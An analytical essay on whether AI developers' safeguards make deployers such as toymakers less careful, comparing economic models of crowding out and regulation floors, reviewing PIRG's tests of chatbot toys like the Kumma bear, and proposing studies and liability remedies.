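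As long as deployers still do some of the safety work themselves, the developer's investment in safety depends on the number of deployers, the price of examples, how well the developer's examples transfer, and each side's bargaining power, not on how much damage accidents do. The developer invests in safety for roughly the same reason that it would invest in better documentation.

In this model, crowding out can lower the total cost of safety. The 20 toymakers and the developer together spend 124 on examples when the developer collects 25, but would spend 99 if it collected 100 and the toymakers did nothing. The developer stops at 25 because it pays the full cost of each example and receives only half the saving. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, since the toymakers would together be willing to pay for more examples, but each negotiates alone. If a regulator worried that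 toymakers had stopped testing and pushed the work back to them, the same level of safety would cost more.

The toymaker's target, which reflects only its own losses, limits safety here. Competition between deployers raises the target above the level that would maximize their joint profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But having more competitors also leaves each firm with less profit to protect, which lowers the target.

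### A deployer that adds a fixed step

In its simplest form, the model by Laufer and colleagues has one developer and one deployer. The developer first raises the product's safety by *a*, and the deployer then raises it by a further *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is proportional to *a* + *b*. The developer receives a fixed share δ of the revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each company's safety work costs it the square of the amount it adds. If each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, the developer's profit is δ(*a* + *b*) − *a*² and the deployer's is (1 − δ)(*a* + *b*) − *b*².

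Suppose the developer and deployer share the revenue equally. Another unit of safety then brings the deployer 0.5 and costs it 2*b*, so it stops at *b* = 0.25, regardless of the developer's contribution *a*. The developer likewise adds 0.25, so total safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the developer added 0.5 instead, whether by law or by choice, the deployer would still add 0.25. Total safety would rise to 0.75, with no crowding out and an offset of zero.

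(Laufer and colleagues also analyse a version in which both companies invest in the product's performance as well as its safety. The examples here leave performance out.)

### The assumption that divides the models

In both models, the deployer adds safety until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Tsoy assumes that each further unit of total safety is worth less than the one before, while each unit the deployer adds costs the same. The developer's contribution covers the most valuable units, so the deployer gains less by adding its own. Laufer and colleagues assume that every unit of safety brings in the same revenue and that the deployer's work becomes more expensive as it does more of it. The developer's contribution therefore changes neither the revenue nor the cost of the deployer's next unit.

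A single formula covers both cases. Let *v* be the rate at which the value of another unit falls as total safety rises, and *c* the rate at which the deployer's cost of another unit rises as it does more. For each unit that the developer adds, the deployer cuts its own work by

*v*/(*v* + *c*)

For each unit of safeguards the developer adds, the deployer cuts its own by *v*/(*v* + *c*) units, where *v* is how fast the value of another unit falls as the total rises and *c* is how fast its cost rises as the deployer does more. This formula is derived here from a condition that Tsoy's model shares with the model by Laufer and colleagues. In Tsoy's model *c* is zero, so the deployer cuts one unit for each unit added. In the model by Laufer and colleagues *v* is zero, so it cuts nothing. If value falls as fast as cost rises, the deployer cuts half a unit. Suppose another unit is worth 10 minus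 the current total and costs as much as the number of units the deployer has already done. Without help, the deployer does 5 units. If the developer adds 4 units, the deployer does 3, and the total rises from 5 to 7.

A toymaker that will launch once its bear gives fewer than one bad answer in ten thousand conversations is close to Tsoy's deployer. Better safeguards let it reach that standard and stop testing sooner. A toymaker with two testers and ten days before the factory deadline is closer to the other model, since the testers will work for ten days whatever the developer has done. Small firms may often be in this second position because they have nobody else to assign. But over a longer period they can hire fewer testers, so the response to a safeguard may look small in the first months and grow later.

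I expect most deployers to lie between the extremes, though closer to Tsoy's end for faults the developer's work also addresses. The constant value of safety is the harder assumption to defend, because once a toy bear almost never talks about sex, parents will hardly notice a further improvement. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the deployer's first step always takes little effort, however far the developer has gone. If the developer has already removed the obvious faults, the toymaker's testers may search for days to find one more, which would discourage them from searching at all. But a developer's tools, such as a ready-made moderation tool, can make the deployer's work easier, and the deployer may then do more.

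The two models have very different implications for regulating developers. Under Tsoy's assumptions, a rule that made the developer use 64 examples instead of 25 would leave children exactly as safe as before, and only a rule requiring more than 100 would make them safer. In the other model, all the extra work a rule requires of the developer adds to the child's protection.

### A rule for deployers that makes the developer relax

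Laufer and colleagues add a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, before either company moves. Suppose the rule applies only to the toymaker, whose finished bear must reach 0.4. The bear would reach 0.5 with no rule, but the floor lowers its safety to 0.4 because the developer, rather than the toymaker, cuts its own safety work to zero.

Without the rule, the toymaker adds 0.25 and doesn't make up for anything the developer leaves undone. A developer that did nothing would collect half of 0.25, or 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. With the rule, the toymaker must bring the bear to 0.4, by itself if necessary, so the developer can spend nothing and collect half of 0.4, or 0.2. The toymaker accepts this because its own half of the revenue, 0.2, exceeds the 0.16 that the work costs.

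A developer that does nothing earns half of the floor, so it stops investing once that amount exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. Just above that level, safety drops by a quarter, from 0.5 to about 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.5, final safety equals the floor, so any floor in this range makes the product less safe than having no floor. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. Their worked example uses a floor of 0.49, which lowers safety by only 0.01.

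| Floor set by the regulator | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Finished product 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Finished product 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer's model 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Model 0.1, finished product 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
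| Model 0.5, finished product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(Most of these figures are calculated here from the profit formulas; the floor of 0.5 and 1 is Laufer and colleagues' example.)

This is moral hazard with the parties reversed. The rule guarantees that the toymaker will make up for the developer's neglect, so the developer becomes the protected party and takes less care. A strict floor on the toymaker alone raises safety, to 1 in the table, but the developer then contributes just enough to stop the toymaker from giving up, and it keeps the entire profit. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this model, because the toymaker keeps adding its 0.25.

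The harmful range depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the developer gets a fifth of it, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets four fifths, the range runs from about 0.30 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor on the deployer backfires whenever both companies get a share. In the later version with performance, they proved this for every case in which both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule, provided costs follow the same quadratic form. They also ran 49,686 simulated games to test whether the companies could avoid the problem by renegotiating their shares once they knew the rule. Some floors still backfired.

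A regulator that wants to avoid driving firms out of the market could easily set its first standard somewhat below what responsible firms already achieve. In this model, such a standard can lower safety. When the firms share revenue equally, the loss in safety is tiny if the standard is just below the level they would achieve without a rule, and largest if it is about a quarter below that level.

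### Why rules for both can help both

With a legal safety floor of 0.5 on the developer's model and 1 on the finished bear, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25 instead of 0.19. Each company pays the whole cost of its work but receives only half the revenue, as in Holmström's team problem, so without the floor both do too little even to maximize their joint profit.

The developer and the toymaker cannot easily fix this by agreement. If the developer adds 0.5 on the understanding that the toymaker will do the same, the toymaker can then keep its word and earn 0.25, or add only 0.25 and earn 0.31. Breaking the agreement earns it more, and leaves the developer with 0.125, less than it would have made with no agreement. A developer that foresees this goes back to adding 0.25. The law prevents the toymaker from stopping early, which makes it safe for the developer to do its part. Laufer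 and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Rules that cover both companies can still be too weak. A floor of 0.1 on the AI model and 0.4 on the bear, also in the table, lets the developer drop from 0.25 to 0.1 and leaves the bear at 0.4. A contract might replace the law if the developer could verify the toymaker's safety work and refuse access without it, but the companies in this economic model can only agree on how to share revenue.

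### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy attributes the difference to two features of the other model that have separate effects: its simplified quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining.

In Tsoy's model, the shape of the costs gives the deployer a target. A toymaker that aims for a total of 10 will make up any shortfall in the developer's work, whether or not the law requires it. A legal floor of 8 therefore changes nothing, since the developer could already count on the toymaker to reach 10. Laufer and colleagues trace free riding to weak regulation, but in Tsoy's model it is part of the ordinary market, where the developer does only as much of the work as its customers will pay to avoid doing themselves.

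Bargaining matters when the developer has gone beyond the toymaker's target. Suppose the developer supplies 12 units of work and the toymakers add none. A floor of 11.5 on the toymakers would require them to step in if the developer stopped, and a developer that earned a fixed share of their sales might be tempted to stop. In Tsoy's model the developer gains nothing by stopping, because it would bear part of the toymakers' costs through a much lower access fee.

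A rule therefore backfires only if the deployer would make up for the developer's neglect under the rule but not without it, and the developer loses no income when the deployer has to do more. A large customer that negotiates its own price can demand a lower one if the developer neglects safety, but a small toymaker that pays the listed price per word can only switch to another developer. On this point, Laufer and colleagues may describe small deployers better, even if Tsoy describes their testing better.

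The same bargaining changes the effect of liability. If a regulator moves part of the existing accident costs from the deployers to the developer, the one-party model of care predicts that the toymaker will be less careful. In Tsoy's extension of the model, only the access fees change, rising to cover the developer's new costs. But the extension lets the developer and each deployer negotiate the deployer's level of safety work along with the price. That assumes the developer can verify the work and hold the deployer to it, which removes the main condition for moral hazard. The result would not hold if the developer could not see the toymaker's tests.

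### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Both models add the developer's work to the deployer's, but many safeguards do not combine this way. In the early 2000s the economist Hal Varian distinguished three kinds of system whose reliability depends on several parties. Under total effort, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as when villagers pile up sandbags. Under weakest link, it depends on whoever does least, as when each landowner maintains one stretch of a dike. Under best shot, it depends on whoever does most, as when several gunners fire at one missile and one hit is enough.

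Varian showed that with total effort and with best shot, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others free ride on it. With weakest link, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from maintaining their stretch of a dike higher than the lowest one.

The table below shows how much this matters for the toymaker with a target of 10, with the two sides' work combined in each of these ways. The toymaker still minimises the cost of its own work plus 100 divided by the level of safety.

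| Developer's work (worth to the toymaker) | Total effort: toymaker adds → safety | Weakest link: toymaker adds → safety | Best shot: toymaker adds → safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 → 10 | 4 → 4 | 10 → 10 |
| 6 | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 | 0 → 6 |
| 8 | 2 → 10 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 8 |
| 12 | 0 → 12 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 12 |

In a weakest-link model, where safety equals the lower of the two parties' efforts, better work by the developer leads the toymaker to do more, and there is no moral hazard until the toymaker reaches its own target. In a best-shot model, where safety equals the higher effort, an improvement by the developer from 4 to 6 lowers safety from 10 to 6. At 4, the toymaker finds the developer's work too poor to rely on and does its own to a high standard. At 6, the toymaker stops doing its own work, because the developer's is good enough and doing better would mean starting from scratch. This offset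 is above 100 per cent, even though the toymaker understands the safeguard perfectly and is better off.

Few real safeguards belong to only one type, and the same one can change type with the fault in question. These are the closest matches:

- **Total effort:** training a model to refuse sexual content for minors, and searching for faults that could appear in any product. The toymaker's examples and tests add to the developer's and partly repeat them.
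- **Weakest link:** a children's filter that depends on the toymaker to report ages correctly, a moderation score that the toymaker's software must act on, and a ban on an abusive user, which fails if the toymaker lets the user open a new account. Trained refusals also belong here when the deployer fine-tunes the model, since careless fine-tuning can undo the developer's work.
- **Best shot:** automatic blocking of a particular request, such as a question about making a chemical weapon. If the developer's check stops it, a second check by the toymaker adds nothing.

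Filters that miss different things are closer to the total-effort model, in which safety depends on everyone's combined effort, because a second filter catches some of what the first let through. Deliberate misuse tends to move a safeguard towards the weakest-link model, in which safety depends on the least protected point. A child finds faults more or less at random, so each extra test reduces the danger a little, but a determined abuser looks for the one route that nobody has closed. To judge whether its safeguard will weaken deployers' care, a developer therefore needs to ask what a deployer's own work adds once the safeguard is in place.

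If a developer's model can help someone attack a computer network, and the attacker can choose among a thousand products built on it, the risk depends on the product with the weakest checks. Careful checks by the other 999 companies protect their own reputations but do little for the victim.

### What the models leave out

In both models, the deployer wants its product to be safe and can only add to the developer's safety work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce safety, and leave that case for later research. The models also do not describe a deployer that earns money from misuse, for example by selling an unrestricted chatbot under another name. This deployer does no safety work for a better safeguard to crowd out. It may instead evade the safeguard or move to a model without one, which reduces the safeguard's benefit but is not moral hazard. Advice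 based on these models, such as making deployers bear more of the losses, may not deter a company that expects to disappear before anyone sues it.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lesser errors that become rarer, in a regular way, as a company trains on more examples. Rare disasters may not follow such a pattern, and nobody can learn the pattern from a few of them. The incentives also differ. Suppose an accident costs the toymaker 100 and society 10,000. With the same formulas, the toymaker still aims for a total of 10, while the best total for society would be 100. Since the toymaker cuts its own work as the developer adds more, the developer would have to supply all 100, which at ρ = 1/2 means 10,000 examples. Raising the penalty eventually stops helping, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

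Even for ordinary harm, counting the victims does not always justify more safety work in Tsoy's model. An appendix adds harm to consumers that the companies do not pay for. Safer models reduce the companies' accident costs, so the companies sell more, and each extra sale carries the risk that training cannot remove. If most of the harm comes from that remaining risk, safety work can cause more harm through extra sales than it prevents. This is a form of Shavell's activity-level effect. It is probably minor for most AI products, though perhaps not for a toy whose main danger is that children grow attached to it.

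Both models also assume that the deployer knows exactly what the developer has done. If Tsoy's toymaker overestimates the developer's help, it can end up less safe than with no help at all, as with an overrated filter. For example, it might count the developer's 64 examples as worth 8 of its own, when for a bear they are worth only 2. It would then add 2 of its own and reach a total of 4, instead of the 10 it would have reached without help.

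Overestimating the developer's safeguards does no harm in the model by Laufer and colleagues, because the toymaker adds 0.25 whatever it believes about the developer. A false sense of security does damage only to the extent that deployers reduce their own work in response to real safeguards, so measuring either effect would reveal a good deal about the other.

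## What do deployers actually do when developers supply safeguards?

No published study appears to measure how much a company's own testing changes when an AI developer adds or removes a safeguard. The best-documented case is Kumma, a talking bear whose maker did more about safety after a consumer group exposed it and OpenAI cut it off. Surveys of software developers and experiments on people who check a machine's work provide some indirect evidence.

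### The tests of November 2025

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots. They could fully test only three because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in conversations that ranged from a few questions to an hour. The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, so the results show what each toy could say but not how often it said it.

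The teddy bear Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could switch it to other companies' models on a web page. On GPT-4o, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. On Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match. Some later press accounts confused the two models. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* credits the answers about knives and pills to Mistral, but PIRG's report says they came from the default setting.

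The worst answers came in long conversations on GPT-4o. When a researcher raised sex or drugs early, Kumma tended to offer a little information and then change the subject. After ten minutes or more, it described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. OpenAI had already said publicly, in August 2025, that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, so a toymaker that had read the statement would have known to run long tests.

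The other two toys kept firmer limits. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model, usually said it wasn't sure or changed the subject, and Miko 3, a small robot, usually referred the child to a grown-up. Murray and colleagues think at least three of the four toys depend partly on some version of OpenAI's technology. If so, companies using the same developer's technology put very different amounts of work into their own products. FoloToy, unlike some of its rivals, did not claim on its website to have built robust guardrails.

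Design explains part of the difference. Miko 3 mostly didn't retain earlier questions, so a conversation had little chance to drift. In *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025), business professor Subodha Kumar said that Kumma let a full language model answer freely, while other toys may combine a model with programmed limits. The toys may also have run on different versions of OpenAI's models, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much each company's own safeguards added.

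### Suspension, audit and return to sale

Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe", and said it gives customers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools or whether they used them.

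OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and did not disclose the terms. On 19 November FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn its Kumma bear and its other AI products and was auditing their safety. FoloToy described the measures in general terms, as a company-wide audit, stronger content moderation and new safety rules applied through its cloud system. The review lasted about a week, and the bear was back on sale at the same $99 price before the end of November.

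Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes when PIRG tested it again in December. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* cites PIRG's remark that the bear was "better behaved" and says that the company's own rules, not the behaviour of any one model, now keep its toys safe. It does not say how FoloToy had tested the bear before launch.

It is unclear which model the improved bear ran on. Landymore found two GPT-5.1 models among the options on FoloToy's web page and concluded that OpenAI had apparently restored the company's access, though neither company confirmed this. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The following March, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but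 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened another account under a different name. If it did open another account, suspension is a weak restraint, since a banned company could return with a new email address and a credit card. A better model could also have improved the bear in the December re-test without any extra care by FoloToy.

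### What developers ask before giving access

PIRG's next report, in March 2026, examined how easily anyone could build such a toy. Landymore writes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the researchers signed up as customers of five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers meant to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a toy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

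NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Meta, as the platforms on which PIRG built its imitation bear. The two accounts are compatible if NBC left Meta out. Together they imply that Anthropic, the only developer that asked about children, was also one of the three on whose platforms PIRG built the bear. Asking gave Anthropic information about a customer's plans but evidently didn't stop the experiment.

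PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading AI models. Google forbids customers to use its models in products for minors, yet sellers claimed that at least five toys ran on its Gemini models. Some of these claims may be false, since naming a famous model helps sell a toy, and outsiders can't easily check them.

In response to PIRG's report, OpenAI said that its rules on minors apply to every customer and that it runs automatic classifiers to enforce them. But a developer that doesn't know a customer makes toys can't warn that customer about what the classifiers miss, or make access depend on how well the customer has tested its product. The conditions for moral hazard are therefore present, because the developer supplies the protection but can't see how much care the deployer takes. PIRG did not investigate whether deployers respond by taking less care.

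### A year later

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report and found that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. Parents can now turn off Miko's chatbot, and the robot no longer pleads with a child who wants to stop playing. But the GoLabs AI Panda, a newcomer, discussed sex explicitly, as did the Alilo Smart AI Bunny for the second year running.

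The toys' safeguards again weakened during long conversations, the bunny's after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, R.J. Cross, who ran the tests, said that both toys at first treated the user as a child but later stopped. Turning the panda off and on again did not restore its safeguards, so a young child could continue a conversation that an older brother had left.

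PIRG's Maryland branch told CBS News that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous objects at home, and that two explained how to light a match (*Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*). If Kumma was one of the seven, as the ConsumerAffairs account suggests, it had only partly improved.

By then the strongest pressure on toymakers came from shops and state governments. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed products that PIRG had criticised. Amazon later removed most AI chatbot toys for children from its American site and began requiring approval before a brand could sell one, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports that New York banned the sale of such toys for five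 years, in a law that takes effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Studies of toymakers' conduct after 2026 will have to separate the effects of these measures from those of model developers' actions.

### Why was Kumma so poorly protected?

FoloToy may have relied on OpenAI's safeguards. It may also have been unaware of how such models fail, in a hurry to sell, or aware that a failure would do it little harm. Nobody outside the company knows how much it tested. In a statement published by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, Cross said that outsiders have "practically no idea" how AI toys are tested before release, but that makers could easily have spotted many of the faults if they had looked harder.

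If FoloToy had cut back its own work because OpenAI was doing the same work, Kumma should have been weakest where OpenAI's protection looked strongest and better elsewhere. OpenAI's policies forbid exposing minors to sexual content but say much less about disclosing where a family keeps its knives. Kumma did badly on both, and it also did badly when running on Mistral's model, where OpenAI's safeguards could not have helped. This looks more like low care overall than like a company saving its effort for what the developer had left undone. But FoloToy could also have overestimated what any big developer's safeguards cover and neglected everything as a result.

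Cross told CBS News, in *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*, that many developers lack the "technical know-how" to make an adult chatbot safe for children. That explanation is plausible for a small firm before its first scandal, but less convincing for Alilo, whose bunny failed again a year after PIRG published its findings about it. Alilo may have known about the fault but not how to fix it, though FoloToy stopped the most serious answers from its own toy within weeks.

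If a week's work was enough to remove the worst answers, FoloToy could have done it before launch and delayed its sales by a week. Perhaps nobody there thought of it, or perhaps a week's delay seemed too expensive when the likely penalty for a bad answer was small. The actual penalty was small, since FoloToy missed only a couple of weeks of sales and was selling again in time for Cyber Monday.

These explanations predict different responses to what the developer does next:

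| Why the deployer tests little | Developer removes a filter | Developer threatens suspension |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on the filter | Tests more | Tests more |
| It does not know what to test | No change | Little change until someone explains |
| It has a fixed launch date | No change | Little change unless the launch can wait |
| Failure costs it almost nothing | Little change | Tests more |

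OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy did both things in the table. It removed whatever protection FoloToy had from OpenAI's models, and it punished the company. The audit that followed is equally consistent with a deployer that had lost its protection and with one that had been indifferent to safety until failure brought a penalty.

Some details suggest that FoloToy improved because it was punished rather than because it lost OpenAI's protection. FoloToy audited all its products and says it paused sales as soon as it learned of PIRG's findings. If so, the bad publicity prompted these steps as much as the suspension did. A company that tested more only because it had lost OpenAI's protection could have relaxed once it found another model, yet PIRG still found Kumma improved a year later. Miko also improved, though no developer is known to have cut it off. This evidence is weak, because FoloToy has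 an incentive to describe its pause as voluntary, and three toys are too few to separate the effect of publicity from differences between the firms.

### How software developers describe their own part

The most relevant study of deployers in general is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), by Haoyu Gao and colleagues. They interviewed 18 people who build software on models that others had trained, surveyed 86 more, and analysed 874 incidents from a public database of harm caused by AI. Most of the people they spoke to knew about problems such as biased answers and leaks of private data, but their safety practices fell short of what they knew, especially when they prepared a project and chose a model. Without concrete guidelines, some teams checked far more than others, and poor documentation from the models' suppliers made the work harder.

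This supports the ignorance explanation, or at least a version in which deployers know that AI can do harm but don't know what to do about it. The evidence for reliance is less direct, because a team that chooses a model without examining its safety may be trusting the supplier or may not have thought about safety. People who volunteer for a study on AI safety probably care about it more than the average toymaker does, so typical practice may be worse.

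Gao and colleagues did not set out to compare developers who use well-protected models with those who use poorly protected ones. Even if they had, the comparison could have hidden any crowding out if careful companies prefer well-protected models, or exaggerated it if careless companies do.

Audits of finished products show how the products behave, but they can't separate the deployer's conduct from the developer's. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media for families, found that 27 per cent of the answers it got from AI toys were unsuitable for children, although every toy had guardrails on sensitive topics. Later in 2026 it put more than 600 prompts to five toys, and all five failed. Each answer depends on the developer's training and filters and on whatever the toymaker added.

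An auditor could separate the toymaker's safeguards from the model's by sending the same prompts to the toy and directly to the model inside it. If the bare model gave 40 unsuitable answers in 100 (an invented figure) and the toy gave 27, the toymaker's own instructions and filters would have removed 13. By repeating the test whenever a developer released a safer model, auditors could see whether toymakers' contributions shrank. They would need to know which model each toy runs on, and the confusion over Kumma shows how hard that can be to find out.

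### Experiments on people who check a machine's work

People who use an automated aid can miss events they would have caught without it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. On the events the aid missed, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who monitored the instruments without an aid.

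Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), is closer to commercial work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with AI recommendations, and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse one, so the offset was above 100 per cent.

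Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested how partial protection affects trust in the items it doesn't cover. They showed people a mix of true and false news headlines and, for some participants, attached warnings to some of the false ones. People trusted the headlines with warnings less. But they trusted the unlabelled false headlines more than participants who saw no warnings did, presumably because they assumed someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. This extra trust disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing label no longer suggested approval.

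A deployer could make the same mistake as Pennycook's readers. If the developer's filter blocks a test question about sex but not one about matches, the toymaker's engineers may assume that answers about matches are safe.

But these results may not apply directly to companies. Students and hired recruiters lose little if they make a mistake, while a company can lose its product. A company also makes testing decisions in meetings over several weeks, and can assign someone to question the filter full-time. On the other hand, a person who misses an alarm is only inattentive, whereas a company may deliberately cut its tests because it has concluded that the developer's tests make them less valuable. None of these experiments measured how much a company tested after being told that a safeguard was present. They make reliance a plausible cause of reduced testing, but they don't show how large the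 effect is among deployers.

### A study that could measure the response

A developer could measure the response by comparing its customers' testing before and after it strengthened a safeguard. Suppose it improves its filter for sexual content in products for the general public. Makers of toys, games and companion chatbots would notice, but companies that use the same model to sort invoices would not. The invoice companies could serve as a comparison group, since testing may fall everywhere as tools get better. If the makers of consumer products cut their testing before each release from ten days to seven, while the invoice companies cut theirs from ten to nine, the filter would account for two of the three days.

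Researchers should also count tests by subject. If a toymaker halves its tests for sexual content and uses the time to test what its toy says about matches and medicines, which the filter doesn't cover, children are probably safer. If it cuts its tests on every subject, it has wrongly assumed that the filter covers them all.

To calculate the offset, the developer also needs the filter's expected benefit, the figure that car-safety researchers dispute. It can estimate this by running the new filter on conversations saved from before the change. Suppose the products in the first group gave 50 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, and the new filter would have blocked 30 of them. If the rate falls to 29 rather than the expected 20, the offset is 9 out of 30, or 30 per cent, assuming nothing else changed the rate. The developer may have saved no conversations from products aimed at young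 children, so for those it would have to use a fixed set of test questions.

Testing is harder to observe than harmful answers. A developer could give each customer a separate access key for tests and count the requests made with it. It can already see whether a customer calls its moderation tool, though not what the customer does with the scores. Researchers would have to ask companies about their filter settings, hours of human review and tests run on other systems, and some companies would exaggerate. Collecting the answers before each release would help, because nobody would know yet whether the product would cause trouble.

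Withdrawing a safeguard would allow the same comparison in reverse, provided the developer's reasons were unrelated to its customers' conduct. Germany, for example, agreed to end the guarantee for its savings banks under pressure from Brussels. Suspending a misbehaving customer does not meet this condition, because the developer acts after something has gone wrong, when the customer would probably have changed its behaviour anyway.

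Randomising what deployers are told would be better still, and need not leave anyone less protected. The developer could switch on the new filter for all its customers on the same day, but tell a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest three months later. During those three months, both groups would have the same protection, so any difference in their testing would come from the announcement. A third group could receive the announcement with a list of what the filter does not cover, to test whether the response depends on overestimating the filter. The experiment would work only if customers did not share what they had been told with other groups, and some would notice the filter in their own tests anyway.

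The study would need many companies. If changes in testing time had a standard deviation of about six days across firms (an invented figure), researchers would need roughly 140 firms in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average cut of two days, and about 565 to detect a cut of one day. Large developers have thousands of business customers, so they could run such a study. However, a developer that found its safeguards were making customers careless might not want to publish the result, and a company that believed it was being studied might test more than usual.

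Independent researchers could run a smaller experiment. They could hire professional programmers to turn a language model into a children's storyteller, run a filter for everyone but tell only a random half about it, and record how many test questions each programmer asks and on what subjects. Part of the programmers' pay would have to depend on how the finished product performs on a hidden set of questions, because otherwise they would lose nothing by being careless. The researchers could also vary that part of the pay to see whether people with more to lose still relax when they hear about the filter.

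## How can safeguards be given without weakening deployers' care?

A developer can supply a safeguard and still give deployers a reason to be careful, mainly by having them bear some of the loss when something fails. Insurers and governments do this in several ways, most of which have a counterpart in AI. Withholding the safeguard would make people safer only if deployers' response to having it cancelled its whole benefit or shifted harm onto people less able to cope with it.

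In the exponential model of care, a remedy has to raise the deployer's loss from an accident. When an accident costs the toymaker 100, a 90 per cent filter leaves the accident rate at 1 per cent, because the toymaker cuts its care to match. If an accident cost it 200, the rate would be 0.5 per cent, with or without the filter. Under other assumptions about testing, reduced care cancels less of the filter's benefit, but a deployer with more to lose still takes more care.

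### Leaving part of the loss with the deployer

If the toymaker bears the first 20 of its accident losses and the developer pays the rest, the toymaker takes 3.0 units of care and has an accident rate of 5 per cent. The rate is 10 per cent if the toymaker bears only the first 10.

The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* proposes cost-sharing for the companies that develop AI models. After each new release, the company would pay the first part of any resulting loss, and then perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the rest, including legal costs. The company would therefore have its own money at stake when it decides how fast to launch and whether it could undo the launch. For the first two or three days after a failure, it would pay no percentage share of urgent repairs, so that it would not delay them to save money.

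A deployer could face the same terms for each product update, but a toymaker with capital of 10 cannot pay the first 20 of any loss. The memo suggests collateral, such as a bank's letter of credit, which a small firm may struggle to get. Cost-sharing can also lead firms to report incidents late.

It does not help with a filter, which leaves the toymaker's own losses unchanged. There, the law can make carelessness more expensive by making deployers pay for more of the harm they do to others. California's AB 316, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The toymaker may still argue that the developer was at fault, so the law leaves open how the two would divide the damages.

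### Pricing by record

Insurers can charge more to firms with past claims, so that one careless year raises a firm's premiums for several years. This works only if accidents are frequent enough to distinguish careful firms from careless ones. If a careful toymaker has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance, 95 per cent of the careful ones will have a clean record after five years, but so will 59 per cent of the careless ones. By then they may all have changed AI models several times.

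A developer has better data because it can count small failures. If careless customers' products generate 50 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations and careful customers' products generate 20, the developer could tell them apart after a busy month and charge the careful customers less. It would have to count the answers its filter blocked as well as those that got through, because a good filter would otherwise make every customer look careful.

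Such a price would also penalise a company whose users are hostile, and might lead it to send its riskiest conversations to another developer. Insurers have less information. According to the memo, they will probably start with rough indicators such as revenue and industry, because AI products change faster than loss data accumulate. Careful firms would then pay the same as careless ones and so subsidise them.

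### Cover that depends on care

OpenAI's copyright indemnity lapses if the customer ignores the company's filters. This condition suits the risk because the filters reduce copying, and because OpenAI can check a filter setting far more easily than whether a toymaker tested its toy bear.

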